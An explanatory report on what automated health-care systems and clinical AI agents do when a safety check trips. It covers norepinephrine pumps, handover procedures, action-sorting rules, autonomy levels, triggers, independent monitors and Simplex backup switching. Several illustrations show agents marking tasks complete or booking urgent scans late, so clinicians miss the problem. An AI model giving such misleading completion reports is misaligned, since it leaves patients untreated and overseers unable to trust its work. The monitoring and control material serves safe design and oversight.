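# Keeping low-risk AI actions running while staff are called to decide

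## What a system can do when a safety check trips

Automated systems in health care adjust drug infusions and ventilator settings, transcribe prescriptions and answer patients' messages. Many run safety checks in the background that compare a sensor signal, a dose or a patient's words with what the designers expected. When a check fails, the system leaves normal operation, so its designers must decide in advance what it does next. Safety engineers have traditionally made systems stop, but in patient care stopping can do as much harm as carrying on. The system can instead limit itself to a small set of safe actions, call a member of staff at once and leave the consequential decision to that person.

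Suppose a patient in intensive care has septic shock, and a pump is infusing norepinephrine, a drug that keeps blood pressure up by narrowing the blood vessels. A controller reads the pressure from a catheter in an artery and adjusts the pump. Then the cable to the pressure sensor comes loose while the nurse is in another room. The lost signal is a safety trigger, a condition that makes the system leave normal operation. The system can stop the infusion, carry on as though nothing had happened, or hold the infusion at a fixed rate while it calls the nurse.

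### What each response risks

The first design, which engineers call a hard stop, blocks all further action until a person intervenes. This rules out a wrong dose, but here it also takes away a drug that the patient depends on. Norepinephrine has a half-life in the blood of two to three minutes, and interrupting it can cause severe hypotension (Waterson and Bedner, 2019, *Types and Frequency of Infusion Pump Alarms and Infusion-Interruption to Infusion-Recovery Times*). With that half-life, between 18% and 31% of the drug remains five minutes after the pump stops. Even the gap while a nurse swaps an empty syringe for a full one can destabilise the circulation (Greau, Lascarrou and colleagues, 2015, *Automatic versus manual changeovers of norepinephrine infusion pumps in critically ill adults*).

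Staff usually restart such infusions quickly. Waterson and Bedner, who worked for the maker of the pumps they studied, found median restart times of 7.5 to 17.5 seconds across four kinds of intensive care unit. They also report some responses longer than 13 minutes, although the longest time in their summary table is about seven and a half minutes. Even after seven and a half minutes, more than four-fifths of the norepinephrine would be gone.

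Carrying on unchanged has a different danger, which the arithmetic of a common controller makes plain. Sriram, Abar and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure*, tested a prototype in computer simulation, on a laboratory bench and in two anaesthetised pigs. It sets its output *u* from the error *e*, the gap between the target pressure and the measured one:

u(t) = Kp · e(t) + Ki · ∫ e(t) dt + Kd · de(t)/dt

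The first term responds to the size of the gap, the second to how long the gap has lasted, and the third to how fast it is changing. Suppose the loose cable produces a reading of zero against a target of 65 mmHg. The first term jumps and stays high, while the second grows for as long as the false reading lasts. With the constants from the computer simulation (Kp = 0.3 and Ki = 0.014), the second term exceeds the first after about 21 seconds, whatever the size of the gap. Unless some other limit stops it, the pump reaches its maximum rate, and a patient whose true pressure may have been adequate receives more and more of a drug that constricts the arteries.

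Software can avoid that runaway by filling the gap with the last good reading, but this only postpones the problem. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* (Felippe, Dias and colleagues, 2026) accepts this for very short gaps but calls it hazardous for prolonged ones, because old values create false confidence that the loop is stable. If the patient starts to bleed during the gap, the screen may still show blood pressure on target. Similarly, if the link between controller and pump breaks, the pump may keep carrying out an outdated command.

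In restricted continuation, the system keeps delivering the drug but stops adjusting the dose, because it no longer has the information to do so. For a future version of their system, Sriram and colleagues suggest a "safe mode" with a fixed infusion rate inside set limits and loud alarms to alert staff. *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives a similar example, in which a drug device with a disconnected sensor notifies the user and continues to deliver therapy at a predetermined level.

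Blood pressure in patients with shock is extremely sensitive to even slight changes in infusion rate, according to *Modified Quick Change Method for Norepinephrine Syringe Exchange in Critically Ill Patients*, so switching a patient to a different, preset rate is itself a disturbance. Even a well-chosen rate becomes less suitable as the patient's condition changes. Holding it is low-risk only while the worst plausible harm to this patient over the expected wait stays small and reversible.

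The design also depends on someone responding to the alarm. Sriram and colleagues note that pump alarms today need a clinician close enough to notice them, and that pumps do not routinely message staff elsewhere. If the nurse is out of earshot of the bedside alarm, the pump keeps running at its fixed rate without the nurse knowing that a safety check has tripped.

### Why "off" suits a saw better than a treatment

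Engineers call a system fail-safe if it responds to a fault by moving to a state in which it cannot cause harm, usually by giving up its function. A fail-operational system continues to perform its full function despite the fault, usually because a spare component takes over. Graceful degradation lies between the two, with the system continuing at reduced performance or with fewer functions. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) found that publications on automated driving often used such terms without defining them, and that existing definitions were partly ambiguous. It uses "fail-degraded" for something close to graceful degradation.

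To be fail-operational, the norepinephrine controller would need a second continuous pressure signal of the same quality. Sriram and colleagues report that clinicians rarely place a second arterial catheter and commonly use an inflatable cuff for comparison. A cuff measures pressure only when it inflates, about once a minute in the obstetric systems that Felippe and colleagues reviewed, and pressure can fall unnoticed between readings. They consider the cuff usable as a fallback, with smaller dose steps and a warning to the clinician after two missed readings. Switching to the cuff under those conditions would be a form of graceful degradation.

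A circular saw can stop when a safety check trips, because the danger comes from the moving blade and delaying the cut doesn't harm the plank. Industrial safety has therefore relied on what the German industry association ZVEI calls the dogma of stopping as quickly as possible after a fault. A factory that stops loses production, and ZVEI also observes that unwanted downtime gives people a reason to tamper with the safety equipment.

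A disease continues when its treatment stops, so the automated insulin infusion for intensive care in *In silico evaluation of a control system and algorithm* never drops to zero. Some flow must continue to keep the catheter from blocking, and patients with type 1 diabetes, who make no insulin of their own, need a minimum amount to prevent ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. When glucose falls to a critical level, the system cuts insulin to that minimum and starts a glucose infusion.

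Other treatments can be switched off much more safely. The RNS System is an implant that stimulates the brain to treat epilepsy. When its battery voltage falls below a threshold, it suspends therapy, detection and all measurement. *Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation* (2025) classes this as a transition to a predefined safe configuration. Patients can also suspend stimulation by holding a magnet near the implant, unless the clinician has disabled that function. While the device is suspended, the patient loses the benefit of the treatment, but the device cannot overstimulate the brain.

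Whether continuing is safe can also depend on how long it lasts. *A Pathophysiological Model-Driven Communication for Dynamic Distributed Medical Best Practice Guidance Systems* (2016) describes a stroke patient who is receiving tPA, a clot-dissolving drug, when the wireless link between devices fails. It classifies the infusion as a "transient" safe state, which is acceptable only for a limited time. An "open-loop" safe state remains safe for the longest time the procedure can last, even if no further message arrives. The proposed protocol moves the system into a new state only after identifying an open-loop safe state to fall back on.

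*Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of fault tolerance in computer-controlled physical systems, reports that medical devices are often designed to shut down conservatively rather than run with degraded performance, even though this means more false alarms. This is a general tendency across infusion pumps, implants and surgical robots, so it doesn't establish what any one treatment needs. For norepinephrine, the short half-life is a strong argument against conservative shutdown.

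### Closed-loop devices and fallback mode

The blood-pressure controller is a closed-loop device, meaning a medical device that measures a patient variable and automatically adjusts treatment in response. The FDA describes such a device as having three parts: a sensor, a control algorithm, and an actuator that delivers the treatment (here, the pump). The FDA's full term is "physiologic closed-loop controlled device", and its definition includes devices that remove energy or a substance as well as those that deliver it, such as a machine that cools a feverish patient to a set temperature.

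Manufacturers of such devices can follow an international standard, IEC 60601-1-10, which the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in 2007. FDA takes its definition of fallback mode from clause 3.11 of the 2020 edition. A fallback mode is a "mode of operation (or state)" that the device enters when it "stops operating due to detection of a fault".

The words "stops operating" can mislead, because they refer to the automatic adjustment and not necessarily to the treatment. In FDA's example of a disconnected sensor, the drug keeps flowing. The definition covers both a pump that holds a fixed rate and an epilepsy implant that shuts itself down. A manufacturer can therefore truthfully say that a device has a fallback mode without telling a hospital whether the patient will keep receiving treatment.

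The definition is also narrow because it requires a fault. If a patient tells an automated telephone service about crushing chest pain, the service should leave normal operation even though nothing in the system has broken. To cover such cases, "fallback mode" should mean the restricted way of working that a system enters after any safety trigger, such as a broken sensor or a reported danger symptom.

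### What a handover procedure has to define

A fixed infusion rate gives staff time for a handover, the transfer of control from the system to a person. The SAM demonstrator project addressed this step in the University of York's *2.6 Handling change during operation*, practical guidance on AI in health care. The project warns that clinicians who no longer make the moment-to-moment decisions may lose track of the patient's situation and then intervene badly when they are needed. According to the guidance, whoever writes a handover procedure should define four things.

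Safe limits fix how far the AI may go before a clinician must step in. The system may cross a soft limit, which signals that a handover is near, but it must never cross a hard limit. For norepinephrine, a soft limit might be a dose well above what the patient has needed so far, and a hard limit the highest dose that the hospital allows the controller to give. The terms have slightly different meanings for infusion pumps. On the pumps that Waterson and Bedner studied, a soft limit warns a clinician who has programmed an unusual dose but lets them override the warning, while a hard limit forces them to enter a safe dose.

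The procedure must also specify the transfer state, which is what the AI does while the handover is under way. York's options are to continue performing its function, hold its output steady, or return to the last output known to be safe. Switching off is not among them. If the pressure signal was already false for a minute before the check tripped, holding the output steady keeps a dose that the controller calculated from bad readings, whereas returning to the earlier rate undoes the error. York also calls for a limit on how long the transfer state may last.

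The next item is the safe state, by which York means the AI's behaviour after it has given up authority. The AI may switch off and take no further part in the patient's care, or it may keep running in "hot standby", ready to take back control later. Engineers elsewhere use "safe state" for the condition a machine enters straight after a fault, when there may be nobody at the bedside. York can allow the AI to switch off because its safe state comes later, when a clinician is already treating the patient.

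Finally, the procedure needs criteria and a process for re-engaging the AI. Plugging the cable back in restores the signal, but the controller may have no record of what the nurse gave by hand in the meantime. The FDA recommends that a device prompt the user for that information before resuming automatic control, so that limits on the total dose still hold.

York adds that a procedure may need an audit log so the incoming clinician can quickly understand what has happened. It gives no figures for any of these items, so a hospital has to work them out for the drug, the patients and the ward's staffing.

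### Which systems the design applies to

Most of the engineering experience comes from treatment devices. The FDA's examples include anaesthesia machines that adjust the gas or drug they deliver, ventilators that respond to blood oxygen, and automatic insulin systems. All of them act directly on the body, and their designers can often estimate how soon a patient will be harmed if treatment stops or drifts.

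Hospital software affects patients indirectly. York mentions programs that transcribe prescriptions and print syringe labels. Stopping such a program doesn't make a patient's drug level start to fall, but a prescription that never reaches the pharmacy can still leave a patient untreated. A restricted version could keep displaying existing prescriptions and accepting new ones, but hold each new one until a pharmacist has checked it.

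Language-model agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps, such as talking to patients or acting in their records. The IEC (2007) standard does not cover most of them, because it includes neural networks only as controllers of a physiologic variable such as blood pressure. The choice between the three responses still arises for agents. If a patient mentions chest pain while arranging a routine visit, an agent that simply stops leaves the patient without a reply, and one that carries on books an appointment for next week. A restricted agent would tell the patient how to get emergency help, alert a nurse and leave the medical record alone. These restrictions are harder to design than those for a pump, which mainly limit a single rate. An agent may be able to send a reminder and cancel a prescription within the same minute, so somebody has to decide in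 advance which of those actions may continue.

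## Sorting actions into those that continue and those that wait

The same type of action can be harmless for one patient and dangerous for another, so the simplest rule, which sorts by type and lets reminders and appointments continue while prescriptions wait, can let a dangerous action continue. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (Liu and Liu, 2026) describes a hypothetical patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause serious bleeding if its effect becomes too strong. Patients on warfarin need regular blood tests, and this one is travelling when a test is due. Following a clinician-approved protocol, an agent postpones the test briefly, continues the usual dose, reports that the last result was in range and marks the task as complete.

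Each step may be defensible on its own. But if marking the task complete removes the only reminder, nobody may notice that the test was never done. Postponing the test again would be the same action for the same patient, but it could be unsafe because the last result is older and nobody is tracking the next one. Designers therefore have to classify an action in its setting, including the patient, the ward's workflow, what the system has already done and how soon a person can step in. Liu and Liu add that the same gap between tests leaves less chance to correct problems where laboratories and urgent care are hard to reach.

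### Five questions for each action

Designers can use five questions to test whether an action is low-risk for a particular patient, with any plausible harm small and reversible:

1. Can staff undo it, and would they notice in time that they needed to?
2. What is the worst harm it could plausibly do during the waiting period, the time between the safety trigger and the moment a person takes over?
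3. What harm could come from not doing it during that time?
4. Does it depend on the component that may have failed?
5. Who has the authority to do it?

Who approved an action doesn't affect whether staff can undo it. An injected drug, for example, can't be retrieved even if a doctor approved the injection. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, which depends on what the software tool does and what a rollback takes in practice. It treats whether a person must give permission as a separate question.

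Being able to undo an action also doesn't help if nobody notices that it needs undoing. In *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, Liu and Liu (2026) discuss AI that acts physically, for example by repositioning a patient. They divide recoverability into four parts: staff can detect the failure, they can interrupt it, they can reverse its effects or compensate for them clinically, and the consequences are limited. The same division works for software. An agent can't recall a message that a patient has already read, but a nurse can phone with a correction. A cancelled scan can be reinstated in seconds if someone notices.

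The worst harm depends on how long the wait lasts. Missing a routine check for ten minutes is less serious than missing it all night, so the same action can be low-risk on a well-staffed afternoon but not at three in the morning. Designers should use the slow end of the ward's actual response times, because a list based on typical times would not protect the patients who wait longest.

Sorting actions only by the harm of taking them, and not by the harm of leaving them undone, would block almost all of them, which amounts to a hard stop. When a patient reports chest pain, a needless call takes a few minutes of a nurse's time, but the patient could die if a necessary call isn't made. Blocking an agent from changing a treatment must also not interrupt that treatment. In the warfarin example, Liu and Liu let the agent keep contacting the patient, tracking the test and making recommendations,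 but block it from postponing the test again or changing the dose. They point out that restricting the agent is not an instruction to the patient to stop taking the drug.

Some otherwise acceptable actions should not continue because they depend on the component suspected of failing. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a guide for academic medical centres, describes how an agent can act on a copy of the record that is minutes or hours old, after the patient's condition has changed. A broken link to the laboratory makes a dose calculation unreliable but does not affect a pulse reading from the bedside monitor. If the language model itself is suspect, its summaries and drafts are also in doubt, and the system should use fixed text and fixed rules instead.

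Authority is separate from harm, because a harmless action may still be outside what the hospital has allowed the system to do. A safety trigger should never widen that permission. The American Medical Association released a non-binding framework for clinical AI agents in October 2026. According to Kallur's summary, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, it asks providers to define what the AI may do and under what conditions. Who answers for a mistake should depend on what each party had the power to decide and control, what they knew about the risks and whether they could have prevented the harm.

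Permissions are more dependable when the agent can't override them. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a software layer outside the language model that checks each proposed action against written rules before it runs. High-risk clinical orders remain drafts until an authorised clinician signs them, regardless of the model's confidence.

### Combining the answers

Adding up points for the answers would be a mistake. Liu and Liu, discussing how much opportunity remains to correct a patient's care, argue that a good value on one measure should not compensate for a safety-critical deficit on another. For example, an easily reversible dose change is still unsafe if the system calculated it from incomplete data.

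An action can continue if staff could undo it in time, the worst harm it could cause is small, it doesn't depend on the suspect component, and the system is already authorized to take it. If it fails any of those tests, it waits, and the harm of not doing it determines how urgently the system must call someone. Sometimes both acting and waiting could cause serious harm before anyone arrives, as with the norepinephrine pump that has lost its pressure signal. Sorting doesn't solve that problem, so the designers need a safer substitute action, such as a fixed infusion rate, or a faster response from staff.

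Some designs add a middle category. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026), a framework for managing chronic disease, has three routes for an agent's proposed actions. The agent acts alone, a default decision takes effect if a clinician does not respond within a set time, or the action waits until a clinician has reviewed it. The middle route is convenient in normal operation, but after a safety trigger, silence may only mean that the message never arrived. If the default is to go ahead, the action continues after a delay, so it should have to pass the same tests as other actions that continue.

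### Autonomy levels from A0 to A4

Before anything goes wrong, a hospital also needs a way to record how much authority a system has for each action. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, November 2026) proposes five levels of authority. It assigns a level to each pairing of a task and an action within a workflow, so one product can hold several levels at once. The level depends mainly on whether the system can execute the action and whether a person authorises it in the individual case.

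The levels are easiest to follow with one task, such as managing a patient's potassium tablets:

- **A0, informational support.** The system displays the latest potassium result.
- **A1, advisory decision support.** It recommends a lower dose, and a doctor who agrees writes the order.
- **A2, human-confirmed execution.** It prepares the order itself, but the order takes effect only when a doctor confirms it.
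- **A3, bounded delegated action.** It changes the dose within limits set in advance, without a doctor approving that particular change.
- **A4, adaptive autonomous management.** It manages the patient's potassium over time and adapts its approach as the patient's condition changes.

Liu and Liu stress two boundaries. One is the action-enablement boundary between A1 and A2, where the system starts to prepare actions that are ready to execute. Liu and Liu require explicit, informed authorisation for the specific case before such an action goes ahead. The word "informed" matters because a prepared order is easy to accept. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* gives the example of a person who approves an AI-generated order in under five seconds without meaningfully overseeing it.

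The delegation boundary lies between A2 and A3. From A3 onward, the system may act without anyone approving each case at the time. A safety trigger has the most effect at this boundary because A2 actions already wait for a person, while A3 actions would otherwise go ahead.

The proposal includes controls for withholding, downgrading or suspending actions when the conditions that justified them no longer hold. If the potassium results stopped arriving, a system at A3 could withhold a single dose change, drop to A2 so that a doctor had to confirm every change, or suspend all dose changes. Two documents would support these decisions. An "automation scope of practice" records what the system may do and under which operating conditions, and an "autonomy safety case" links that authority to evidence from where the system is used and to the remaining risks.

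A level describes how much authority the AI has, not how dangerous its action is, so it can't replace the five questions. An A3 reminder may be safe to continue, and an A0 display can still mislead a doctor if it presents an old result as current. Liu and Liu also treat greater autonomy as optional and accept that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a task.

The scheme is a proposal and has no outcome data. It has been applied to documented systems and hypothetical scenarios, which shows how the classification works but does not establish that delegated actions are safe. Independent evaluation is still needed to find out whether different people would assign the same level to the same action, how much work the scheme creates and how it affects care.

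### The swollen leg

Booking an appointment seems clearly low-risk. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* places administrative tasks in the lowest of its four risk tiers, where mistakes have little direct effect on patient safety. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* lists scheduling a follow-up visit as an action an agent may take alone, but only if the agent's confidence is high and the patient resembles those the system was built for.

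Sean Kelly, chief medical officer of Imprivata, which sells access-management software to hospitals, gives a counterexample. A patient with new leg swelling needs an ultrasound, and an agent books it for next week. The swelling comes from a deep vein thrombosis (DVT), a clot in a deep vein. Before the scan, the clot travels to the lungs and the patient ends up in intensive care. Kelly presents this as an illustration, not a report of a particular case, and the first remedy Kelly recommends is the kind of product Imprivata sells. But the clinical point can be checked against independent guidance.

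NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, recommends that clinicians who suspect a DVT estimate its probability with the Wells score. Swelling of the entire leg scores one point, and so does a calf at least 3 cm larger than the other. A score of two or more makes a DVT "likely", and the patient should then have an ultrasound, with the result within four hours if possible. If not, NICE recommends a blood test called a D-dimer, interim treatment with a drug that prevents clotting, and a scan result within 24 hours.

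Even a patient with a low score should have a D-dimer result within four hours, or interim treatment while waiting for it. Whether the score is low or high, a scan next week is too late as the first step. An agent can't calculate the score just by adding up points from a referral form, because two points are subtracted if another diagnosis is at least as likely, and a clinician has to judge that.

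The booking is technically reversible because staff can cancel it in seconds, but they can't give the patient back the lost days. If a clinician took over within half an hour and reviewed the appointment, the harm would probably be small. But the agent has marked the referral as complete, so nobody has a reason to look at it, and the actual wait is a week. Liu and Liu make the general point that an action can be technically reversible and still use up the opportunity to correct a patient's care.

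Refusing to book would be no better, because the patient would then have no scan. A safer rule would let the agent book routine ultrasounds on its own, but require it to alert a clinician at once if the referral mentions a newly swollen or painful leg. The agent could reserve the earliest slot in the meantime, and the referral would stay open until the clinician decided how urgent it was.

Completing a task and judging its urgency are different abilities. Liu and Liu cite PatientAgentBench, a test on which agents completed 93% to 100% of their tasks but scored between 32% and 88% on how well they triaged patients, or sorted them by urgency. An agent can therefore be reliable at making appointments but misjudge how soon patients need to be seen.

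### A worked example for one ward assistant

Suppose a software assistant works on a general medical ward. One of its patients has heart failure and worsening kidney function and takes potassium tablets. Too much or too little potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm. This morning's potassium level was low, and a nurse took another sample at noon. At four o'clock, before the noon result has arrived, the assistant's link to laboratory results fails. The separate link for vital signs still works. The assistant calls a nurse, who should arrive within 30 minutes, and the next tablet is due at eight.

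| Action | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read and display vital signs | Continue | The readings don't depend on the laboratory link, and hiding them could delay the discovery that the patient is getting worse. |
| Display the last potassium result | Continue with a warning | The old result is still useful if the screen shows its time and warns that a newer one may be missing. |
| Remind the nurse that observations are due | Continue | An unnecessary reminder costs a moment, and a missed check could matter. |
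| Call a nurse when the patient reports chest pain | Continue | A false alarm does little harm compared with silence. |
| Move a routine physiotherapy session by an hour | Continue | For this patient the delay is harmless, and staff can move the session back. |
| Draft a request for another potassium test | Continue as a draft | Nothing happens until a clinician signs it, and the worst likely result is an extra blood sample. |
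| Postpone tomorrow's potassium test | Wait | With one result already missing, staff may need this test to discover a dangerous level. |
| Cancel a potassium test that looks like a duplicate | Wait | The other test may be the one whose result has not arrived. |
| Change the potassium dose | Wait | The calculation needs the missing result, nobody can take back a swallowed tablet, and the decision belongs to a prescriber. |

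If the assistant used only the morning result, it might raise the dose even though the noon result would have shown that potassium was already too high. Waiting does little harm here because the next tablet isn't due for four hours. If it were due in ten minutes, the assistant would still have to leave the dose unchanged, but it should tell the nurse in its call that someone must decide before the patient takes the tablet.

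*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* has a similar table for clinical agents in normal operation. Agents can read records without human review, review is optional when they route a message to a clinical queue, and each order or change to the medication list requires approval. The ward example matches most of this, but it adds a warning to an ordinary display of records when a result is missing, and it treats one appointment differently from another.

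### When the list is wrong about a patient

One objection is that any fixed list will misjudge some patients. An hour's delay to physiotherapy doesn't matter for the patient with heart failure, but it could for someone who needs a physiotherapist's help to clear mucus from the lungs. Kelly's other examples are a message that sounds minor but describes a heart attack without typical symptoms in a patient with diabetes, and a routine refill that is unsafe because nobody has checked the patient's kidney function.

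Lists can include conditions, however. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (Pan, Liu and Liu, 2026) sorts clinical tasks into four tiers and argues that the assignments should be "dynamic rather than fixed". Follow-up scheduling and monitoring reminders can run within predefined rules, but the case goes to a clinician if the patient's status changes, data are missing or the case falls outside the protocol. Tasks also move to a stricter tier when the patient is unstable or an error would be hard to reverse. On the ward, the physiotherapy rule could become "move the session unless the patient needs help clearing the airway or the record doesn't show whether they do".

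The last part of that rule addresses a harder version of the objection, which is that a condition works only if the system can tell that it applies. Kelly notes that the details that make a patient's case urgent may not be obvious in structured data. Making an action wait when information is missing protects some of these patients, but it also produces more calls to staff, who may start to ignore them if most prove unnecessary.

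The agent could also judge each case as it arises. This might catch exceptions that nobody wrote into the list, but after a safety trigger the agent's judgement may itself be in doubt. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent make the list stricter but not looser. It could hold back a physiotherapy change that the list permits, but it could not release a dose change that the list blocks. The agent should be free to make extra calls for help, but not to suppress one that the rules require.

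Hospitals can also correct the list as they learn where it fails. In ClinGuard, Wu and colleagues keep each rule under version control and track how often staff override it, how often it escalates a case needlessly and how many near misses it catches. If overrides exceed a set ceiling, the hospital tests a new threshold in the background, where it can't affect care, and adopts it only after clinicians have reviewed the results. The system can also gain more autonomy for one type of task and automatically lose it again. Wu and colleagues have demonstrated parts of this on past hospital records but not in live care, and they don't claim that it improves safety or reduces staff workload.

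## Setting the trigger for fallback

A list of safe actions protects patients only once a trigger makes the system switch to it. If the trigger fires too late, even a well-chosen fallback can't prevent the harm, and if it fires too readily, staff spend their time on calls about patients who are fine.

### What can trip the system

The simplest trigger is missing or implausible data. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes two software checks for it. In the first, each component sends a regular "heartbeat" signal, and a missing signal indicates a failure. The second, a reasonableness check, rejects values outside a plausible range. A blood pressure of zero in a patient who is awake and talking would fail this check.

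Data can also arrive too noisy to use. *A comparison of propofol-to-BIS post-operative intensive care sedation* describes controllers that adjust the sedative propofol using the bispectral index, a measure of sedation derived from the brain's electrical activity. When the signal's quality score falls below 50%, the system keeps the infusion at its most recent level and alerts the nurse.

Another trigger fires when a patient measurement or the treatment itself reaches a limit. The propofol system, for example, caps the drug concentration at 15 micrograms per millilitre. The treatment is worth watching as well as the patient because, according to the FDA, a closed-loop device can hold a measurement steady by changing the therapy, so the alarm that would have warned staff never sounds. If a patient's norepinephrine dose doubles overnight while blood pressure stays at 65 mmHg, only a limit on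 the dose will reveal the deterioration.

The FDA also recommends telling the user when delivery has been at its maximum for longer than expected without reaching the target. The patient may be bleeding, the drug may be leaking from a loose line, or the sensor may be wrong. The controller can't fix any of these by giving more drug. The time limit has to allow for the normal delay between a dose and its effect, or the trigger will fire whenever the pump runs at its maximum for a few minutes.

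Some controllers that learn from data can estimate their own uncertainty, and a system can switch to a fallback when that estimate passes a threshold. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) tested this on a learned controller for an electricity network, with a conventional optimising controller as the fallback. At one setting, the trigger removed 88% of the excess cost from breaking operating limits, but the fallback ran 61.5% of the time. On a ward, a trigger that fired that often would leave staff doing much of the work.

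A model can also give a wrong answer with high confidence, particularly for a patient unlike those in its training data. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue against basing the decision on a confidence score alone, and would also check whether the conditions the controller was designed for still hold. They add that a threshold chosen from test results is evidence of how a system has behaved, not a guarantee.

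Finally, some danger signs, such as crushing chest pain or a dangerously low glucose reading, should trigger the fallback whatever a model calculates. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines fixed rules with prediction in a safety layer around a learned diabetes controller. For each proposed action, a model predicts the patient's glucose over a set period, and the layer flags the action as unsafe if the predicted glucose is too low or too high at any point. When the patient's history is too short to start the model, the layer uses only fixed clinical rules, which are cruder.

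### Self-monitoring and independent monitoring

A controller that monitors itself needs no extra equipment and can use internal information, such as its own uncertainty. But a program caught in an endless loop can't report that it is stuck. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) suggest switching to a default command after a time limit, and running the controller on separate hardware so that it can't crash an operating system that other parts depend on.

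An independent monitor can trigger a fallback even when the cause of the main controller's failure is unknown. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a tight turn in May 2016. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and the pilot did not respond to cockpit warnings or the instructor's radio calls. A separate system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), predicted the collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up.

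The monitor can fail too. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a navigation fault could make a system like Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull it towards the ground. The requirements for Auto GCAS therefore block automatic recovery when a supporting subsystem has failed. That makes sense when a pilot is flying the aircraft, but if the monitor on an unattended infusion pump fails, the failure should itself count as a safety trigger, because there may be nothing else monitoring the pump.

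Adding a second copy of a monitor does little against design errors, because both copies contain them. *GURU* (2026), which proposes a supervised multi-agent system for engineering work, cites the nuclear industry's experience with digital controls. The industry's main concern about simultaneous failures is software faults shared by identical copies, and its established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes the same point about learned components and recommends different algorithms or types of sensor. For norepinephrine, a second program reading the same arterial catheter could detect a controller crash, but if the catheter were blocked, both programs would receive the same false reading. An inflatable cuff with its own software could reveal either problem.

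### How the Simplex architecture decides when to switch

Engineers often pair a monitor with a backup controller in a design called the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the design was originally meant for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating them while the system was running. The main controller performs well, but nobody has proved it safe, and today it may be a neural network. The backup performs less well but is simple enough for engineers to verify. They must also verify the switch that selects which controller is in use.

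In a Simplex system for blood pressure, each check would go as follows:

1. The main controller reads the patient's state and proposes a command, such as a new infusion rate.
2. The switch predicts the state that this command would produce by the next check.
3. It tests whether the backup could still keep the patient within the hard limits from that predicted state.
4. If the backup could, the command goes to the pump. Otherwise the switch rejects the command and gives control to the backup.

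An ordinary alarm only checks whether the patient is currently within the limits. Mehmood and colleagues explain that checking the next state is not enough either, because physical systems have inertia and it may already be too late to correct them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car moving at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. It hasn't hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash.

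The switch therefore has to work with the recoverable region, the set of states from which the backup can keep the system within its limits. In mathematical terms:

R = { x : x_b(t) is in A for all t ≥ 0 }

Here A is the set of allowable states, x is the state at the moment of switching, and x_b(t) is the state at time t after the backup takes over. The car's state is in A but not in R. The switch must happen before the system can leave R. A faster or stronger backup makes R larger, so the main controller can run for longer.

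The switch also needs a rule for returning control. If it uses the same boundary in both directions, it could flip back and forth when a patient's state is near that boundary. One remedy is to return control only when the state is well inside the region. Hobbs and colleagues also describe "latched" designs, which stay in backup until a separate condition is met, such as a person's approval.

### A switching point for blood pressure

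Suppose a patient's mean blood pressure must never fall below 55 mmHg. In the worst case it falls by 3 mmHg per minute, the backup takes three minutes to stop the fall, and the system checks once a minute. These figures are illustrative, not clinical recommendations.

Switching point = floor + rate of fall × (backup delay + check interval)
= 55 + 3 × (3 + 1) = 67 mmHg

The extra minute matters because the pressure can fall below the switching point just after a check. Without it, the designers would set the switching point at 64 mmHg. A reading of 64.1 would pass, but the pressure would be 61.1 at the next check and could reach 52.1 before the backup stopped the fall.

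The same figures limit how long software may fill a gap in the signal with old readings. If the last good reading was 75 mmHg, the pressure could have fallen to 67 after 2 minutes and 40 seconds. The system has to switch to the backup by then, even though the pressure may not have fallen at all. The backup must also work without the signal.

A switching point of 67 mmHg is too high if the controller's target is 65 mmHg, as in the earlier example of the loose cable, because the system would enter fallback whenever it held blood pressure at the target. Designers could raise the target, but every patient would then get more of the drug. With a check every ten seconds and a backup that acts within one minute, the switching point would drop to 58.5 mmHg, which leaves room for normal operation.

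### Why patients are harder to predict than robots

The calculation depends on an accurate worst case. If a patient starts to bleed and the pressure falls by 5 mmHg per minute, it could reach 47 mmHg before the backup takes effect. The FDA notes that responses to treatment differ between patients, and within one patient as the disease progresses or other therapies change. It recommends that manufacturers derive the range from normal and worst-case clinical conditions. A wide range is safer but raises the switching point, which again causes needless fallback.

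The definition of R also requires the backup to keep the system safe indefinitely. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a car could steer to the side of the road and stop. Treatment for septic shock has no equivalent, because holding a fixed infusion rate is safe only for a time. Designers can replace "for all t ≥ 0" with "until a clinician takes over", but the recoverable region then shrinks when staff are further away.

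Mehmood and colleagues removed the need to verify the fallback in advance. Their switch checks a whole sequence of future commands while the system runs, and falls back on the last sequence that passed, but this still requires an accurate model of the system. The method in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, 2026) needs no additional model, because its switch uses the learned controller's own estimate of future performance. Malaniya tested it only in four simulated environments, and it needs a fallback already proven to reach the goal and stay there. A dosing rule for shock can't meet that requirement, because nobody can prove that a particular rule will restore and maintain blood pressure in every patient.

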